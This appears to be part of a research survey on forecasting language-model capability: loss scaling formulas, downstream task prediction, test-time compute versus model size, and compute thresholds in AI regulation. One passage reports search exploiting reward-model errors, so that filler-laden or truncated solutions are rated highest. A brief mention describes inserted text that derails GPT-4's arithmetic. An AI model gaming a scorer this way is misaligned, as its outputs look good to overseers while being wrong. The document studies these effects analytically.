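Most forecasts of loss use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the irreducible loss. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting them to small runs. The previous section covers theories of where the exponents come from.

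Small training runs can predict larger ones very accurately when the extrapolation is short. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports curves fitted to runs of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest of those runs. Its loss was slightly below the extrapolated curve, and its benchmark score matched the forecast.

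One known weakness is the plus sign between the last two terms. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, found that this is wrong. Growing both together helps more than the sum of growing each alone. They add one exponent, $k$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

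With $k=1$ this is the Chinchilla formula. They compared the two on an existing collection of runs called Farseer and on a new set of their own. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss, in percent:

| Runs to predict | Chinchilla formula | With the extra exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Farseer, larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 |
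| Meta's runs, inside the fitted range | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Meta's runs, larger models and more data | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Chinchilla formula explained over 99% of the variation inside the fitted range on both sets, but its predictions for Meta's largest runs were still off by 5%. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict larger runs well. The new formula barely helped with the largest Farseer runs. On the original Chinchilla measurements, $k$ came out close to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well.

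An error of 5% matters because, if loss falls with computation at an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times as much computation. The choice of formula also affects how developers would divide computation between model size and training data. Ten times beyond the Farseer data, the two formulas give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ roughly tenfold.

Even when researchers agree on a formula, the data may not determine the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest budget. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the difference arose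 because the usual fitting procedure often stops short of the best fit. However, in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

Much of the trouble probably comes from the irreducible loss. Small runs are far above that floor, so a high floor with a steep curve can look almost the same as a low floor with a shallow one. When Videau and colleagues added their exponent, the estimated floor for Farseer dropped from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't take this as evidence that the floor is near zero, because none of the runs came close enough to show where it is.

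Lourie and colleagues show how this can change a research conclusion. They compared two transformer designs, which place normalisation layers either before or after each block's main computation. If each design has its own floor, the extrapolated curves cross and "after" eventually performs better, but if both share one floor, "before" stays ahead. They preferred "before", partly because it performed better at the sizes they had trained.

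Their study also found that small runs predict well only after thorough tuning. With 4 random hyperparameter settings per model size, no scaling curve was visible. With 64, a curve appeared but extrapolated poorly. With 256, curves fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of a 268-million-parameter model. When extrapolated further, curves fitted to different samples of runs levelled off at very different values. Such thorough searches are practical because the models are tiny, but many published scaling curves probably rest on much less tuning.

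### Which tasks will it be able to do?

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement in it might leave a given skill unchanged or change it greatly. The first very large survey of how skills change with model size was BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors, with Lee as a core contributor. Performance on some tasks improved smoothly as models grew, and these tasks commonly relied on knowledge or memorisation. On others, it stayed near chance and then jumped at some critical size. These tasks often had several steps, or scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

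An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make steady gains in per-token accuracy look like a sudden leap. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it scores 0.1%. At 0.8 it scores 11%, and at 0.95 it scores 60%. Giving partial credit would smooth the curve, but a forecaster who cares about complete answers would still have to convert the partial-credit score into a rate of fully correct answers. Some jumps also remain under a better metric. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research that found some improvements "stubbornly emergent".

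Their own result is probably the strongest evidence for scepticism. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Results on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, got worse with scale, or changed direction. Details of the set-up also affected the results. On one reading-comprehension task, the better of two training datasets depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. Scores on a commonsense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another.

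The 39% figure needs some care. It measures how often one family of curves fits, and a task that jumps may still follow an S-shaped curve that someone could predict with enough data. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a curve that allows for this. For accuracy $Q$, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and training computation $C$,

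$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

The team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula separately to twelve benchmarks. The formula predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a science quiz but 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The more common method first predicts the loss and then converts it into a score. In a separate comparison, this two-stage method had average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Some two-stage fits matched the small runs better but predicted the large ones worse.

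Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how fast a skill will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear, which is the warning a safety team would most want. Forecasts also depend on the training data. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, stayed at chance on maths and code at every budget tested.

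Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied problems that require a model to write out a solution. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for openly available Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They then held out the model trained with the most compute and predicted its GSM8K results from models trained with less. Forecasts based on training compute became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute for $k$ of 1 or 100, and within a factor of about 30 for $k$ of 10,000. For the two smaller values of $k$, the error then levelled off at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate.

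A factor of 100 is a much larger extrapolation than Krajewski's 6.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report claimed an even larger one. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a coding benchmark from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, though performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. Average performance over many problems seems to be much easier to forecast than any single ability.

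All these curves describe models straight after pretraining, which developers now follow with a good deal of reinforcement learning, where successful answers are rewarded. Forecasting is no easier at this stage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to benchmark scores during reinforcement learning, one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation and one that levels off. Both fitted well, but which one extrapolated better varied between runs and between benchmarks.

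A model can also be fragile even if its score was forecast correctly. In 2023, Freeman and colleagues, including Lee, showed that inserting text into a one-digit addition problem could make leading models such as GPT-4 give wrong answers.

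## When can more computation at answering time replace a larger model?

Forecasts of benchmark scores usually assume a fixed way of answering, often a single attempt, but a model can also sample many answers, search through partial solutions or revise its own work. These methods use **test-time compute**, also called inference compute, which is not counted in the training budget. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the extent to which it can replace a larger model. Charlie Snell led the study during an internship at Google DeepMind, Lee was second author, and Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar advised.

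### Three ways to spend the budget

The team gave PaLM 2-S*, a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal bins by how often the model was right, so difficulty here is relative to this model.

**Best-of-N** draws N complete answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Snell's version combined the scores of answers with the same final result. Its scoring model was a **process reward model**, which rates every step of a solution. To train it without human labels, the team had the base model finish many solutions from a given step and recorded how often they were correct.

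**Beam search** uses the step ratings while it is still generating solutions. It samples N first steps, keeps the best-rated ones, continues each in several ways, and repeats until the solutions are complete. It can therefore drop a bad start without generating the whole solution.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples, but its lead shrank with larger budgets, up to 256 samples, and it often fell behind. As the budget grew, beam search got worse in the two easiest difficulty bins. It stayed ahead in the third and fourth bins, and no method made much progress in the hardest bin.

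More searching can hurt because the scoring model makes mistakes, and a stronger search is better at finding them. Some of the top-rated solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve. A regression model makes $k$ random guesses, and a judge picks the one closest to its own estimate. As $k$ grows, the chosen guess approaches the judge's estimate, including any error in it. With a perfect judge, the nearest of $k$ guesses is about $1/k$ away from the truth, so the squared error falls as $1/k^2$. With a poor enough judge, the error falls at first and then rises. They also found a best number of samples in experiments with small language models on school maths.

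The third method was **revision**. Simply asking models to correct their own reasoning had mostly failed, so the team fine-tuned a revision model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a similar correct one. The model then wrote a chain of attempts, with the latest four in its context. Accuracy rose along the chain, but the model had been trained only to revise wrong answers, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The team therefore chose the final answer from the whole chain, by score or majority vote.

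One long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt is usually on the right track. Harder questions generally needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the best settings for each difficulty bin, the team could beat best-of-N with up to four times less computation. With revision, for example, they needed 64 samples instead of 256. Search achieved nearly the same reduction at smaller compute budgets.

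### The exchange rate

To compare this with a larger model, one has to count training as well. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $6ND_{\text{pre}}$ FLOP to train on $D_{\text{pre}}$ tokens and $2ND_{\text{inf}}$ FLOP to generate $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens. A model $M$ times larger costs $M$ times as much on both counts. If the small model is to use the same total, it can multiply its answering computation by a factor $k$, where

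$$6ND_{\text{pre}} + k\cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}} = M\,(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}).$$

Writing $R = D_{\text{inf}}/D_{\text{pre}}$, this gives

$$k = M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}.$$

Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger at three values of $R$:

| $R$ | Small model's answering budget | Which model usually did better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | The small one on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones |
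| 0.79 | 63 times | The small one on easy and medium questions, the larger one on hard ones |
| 22 | 16 times | The small one on easy questions, the larger one on harder ones |

If a model will answer few questions, skipping the larger training run saves a lot of compute per answer. In a heavily used product, that saving is spread over trillions of tokens, so the smaller model's allowance shrinks towards 14 times its normal compute per answer, because the larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token. On the hardest group of questions, extra attempts gained almost nothing at any budget, so the size of the allowance hardly matters.

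### Does the headline hold up?

The experiments support the claim in the study's title that test-time compute "can be more effective than scaling model parameters", but they covered only one model family and one benchmark. The team chose maths because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and has to reason from it. Extra computation would probably help less with questions of fact.

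The comparison also somewhat favored the small model, which benefited from fine-tuning on MATH problems, while the larger model was only pretrained and answered once. The larger model had more parameters but no more training data, which is not the best use of 14 times the computation. The study also doesn't test how a model four times larger does with a handful of attempts, which a developer would want to know.

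Estimating which questions are hard also takes computation, which Snell and colleagues acknowledge they did not count. In their comparison with a larger model, they sorted questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which nobody has in deployment. In the other experiments, the scoring model's estimates of difficulty worked nearly as well at most budgets, but they required 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget.

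An estimate that takes much less computation can recover part of the benefit. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to choose between 1 and 16 samples, using simple features of the question and one quick model call. With about two samples per question on average, DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% on a set of MATH problems, against 51.7% when every question got two. Perfect allocation would have given 57.1%.

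### Putting the answers back into training

Snell and colleagues suggested that a model could learn from the better answers it finds with extra computation. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, had already tried a simple version called ReST-EM. Lee is an author and took part in project discussions. The method has three steps:

1. Sample many solutions to each training problem (32 for MATH).
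2. Keep the correct ones, at most ten per problem so that easy problems don't dominate.
3. Fine-tune the original model on them, then sample again from the improved model.

Formally, each round maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $y$ is a solution sampled from the previous round's model and $r$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With such a reward, this is ordinary training on the correct samples.

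ReST-EM, which trains a model on its own solutions, raised MATH accuracy by 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. The model's own solutions were better training material than human-written ones, even when both sets covered the same questions with one solution each. Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round. On a set of coding problems, the second round lowered test scores, probably because the model was overfitting to only 2,342 training problems.

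A loop like this generates few tokens compared with pretraining, so $R$ is small and the exchange rate favours the small model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) gives DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, as a proof of concept for how far such a loop could go. AlphaGo Zero used search to improve on the moves its network chose, trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated this many times. By the end, even without search, the network played at about the level of a human professional. Ord says it is unclear whether this would work for language models. Go also supplies unlimited games with a definite winner, whereas ReST-EM had a few thousand problems.

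### Models that learn to reason at length

A month after Snell's study, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such a model can try different approaches and fix mistakes within a single answer, without a separate scoring or revision model. Ord reports that o1's score on AIME, a harder maths competition, rose with both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

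In a later essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. On the hardest level of MATH, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points at a fixed length of reasoning. Letting the model reason up to 30 times longer added another 28, so Ord attributes 82% of the gain to inference. The two effects are not fully independent, because the training makes the longer reasoning useful.

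Methods that add search to a fixed model also improved. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters up to 512 samples per question. It scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% for the 405-billion-parameter version answering once. On AIME, it scored 10.0%, compared with 23.3% for the larger model. A 3-billion-parameter model outscored the 405-billion-parameter model on both benchmarks.

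These results are striking, but "1B" doesn't count the scoring model that the search needs, and the scoring models in the study had up to 72 billion parameters. The training compute that Liu and colleagues list for the 3-billion-parameter model also appears to cover that model alone. Results depended heavily on the scoring model, and one rated short answers too highly, which led the search to wrong answers. The benefit was also smaller for stronger models. The best search strategy raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 83.8% to 91.8%.

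On harder problems, training a model on reasoning examples worked much better than adding search. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.7% on AIME with search, while a model of the same size trained on reasoning examples from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3% without search. This second model still depended on a larger one, since it learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.

### Planning for many attempts

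If developers know that a model will make many attempts at each question, they may want to train it differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of samples $k$ to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

The loss here is the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$. With a fixed inference budget $C_{\text{inf}}$ per token, a model of size $N$ can draw $k = C_{\text{inf}}/(2N)$ samples, so doubling its size halves the number of samples. This shifts the optimum towards smaller models trained on more data.

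They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then compared models with equal training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best conventionally trained model scored 27.3% with 455 million parameters, about 21 training tokens per parameter and two attempts. A model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% with about 3,100 tokens per parameter and 27 attempts. Small models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks, and on the three that the team also tested after fine-tuning.

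The direction of this result is plausible, and developers already train small models well past the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain, because the tasks were simple, scores on three of them were below 2%, and the team's recommendations extend to training budgets of $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 400,000 times their largest run. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the samples, and Snell's searches went wrong at this step.

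FLOP counts also don't measure delay. A model writes a chain of reasoning one token at a time, and adding processors speeds this up only to a limited extent. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ran only 1.7 times faster on average with four GPUs than with one.

### Scores now depend on the budget

The strongest recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because its budget ran out.

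Success on software engineering tasks also rose, by about 25%, when the institute raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. About 8% of the security tasks needed more than ten million. The Decoder also reported on a separate study by Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. On security tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

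A forecast of capability at each level of training compute is incomplete unless it also states an inference budget, because the same model can be above or below a danger threshold depending on how much someone spends to run it.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that Ord's account conflates inference scaling with the extra compute that longer tasks naturally need. Longer tasks use more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so the piece argues that only a rise in the AI's cost relative to a human's cost for the same task should count as inference scaling. A companion piece from Redwood Research reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

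AISI's trend data support Redwood on this point. AISI measures time horizons under a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, and two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, still scored well above the earlier trend. A larger token budget can't explain their results, although the newer models may cost more per token. The results also count against Ord's forecast in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that poor returns from reinforcement learning would slow progress and lengthen timelines.

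Inference scaling may still affect how widely a new capability can be used at first. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more computation per task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human experts might then cost more than the experts do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them.

### What happens to legal thresholds?

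Several laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above $10^{26}$ FLOP. California's AI safety law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the US one accounted for inference.

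Ord thinks this could break the whole approach. As a rough rule, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

$$10^{\,24 + 0.7\times 4} = 10^{26.8}\ \text{FLOP},$$

well above the EU line. Almost nobody could afford this for everyday use, but someone might for a few important tasks.

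MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies that returns to inference diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Snell's results on the hardest problems fit this well, since a model that almost never finds the right approach gains little from more attempts. Ord accepts that many methods hit plateaus but expects developers to keep pushing them back. The AISI results suggest he is right, at least for agents, which kept improving well past ten million tokens. But no single exchange rate, including his 0.7, is likely to hold across tasks, because the rate varied so much with difficulty in Snell's study.

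One way to fix thresholds based on training compute is to count inference compute too, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance. Ord objects that a training threshold classifies a model once, while an inference threshold depends on what each user does with the model. He suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he admits that this complicates the rule.

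There is still a good case for keeping training thresholds, because developers can estimate training compute before a model exists and the thresholds apply to only a small number of companies. They also still work for some of the changes described above. Training a small model on far more data, as Roberts and colleagues recommend, uses just as many FLOP, so a limit on training compute would cover it, while a limit on parameters would not. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, is a more serious gap. The 7-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 took about $7.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP to pretrain, a thirteenth of the EU threshold. With added search, it slightly outscored o1 on both of Liu's maths benchmarks.

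Ansari seems right that thresholds work as a first filter but not as a complete system. A regulator could use training compute to decide which developers to examine, then require tests at the largest inference budgets that a serious user might pay for. Controlling use is harder. Ansari reviews twenty inference-stage measures, such as monitoring. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.
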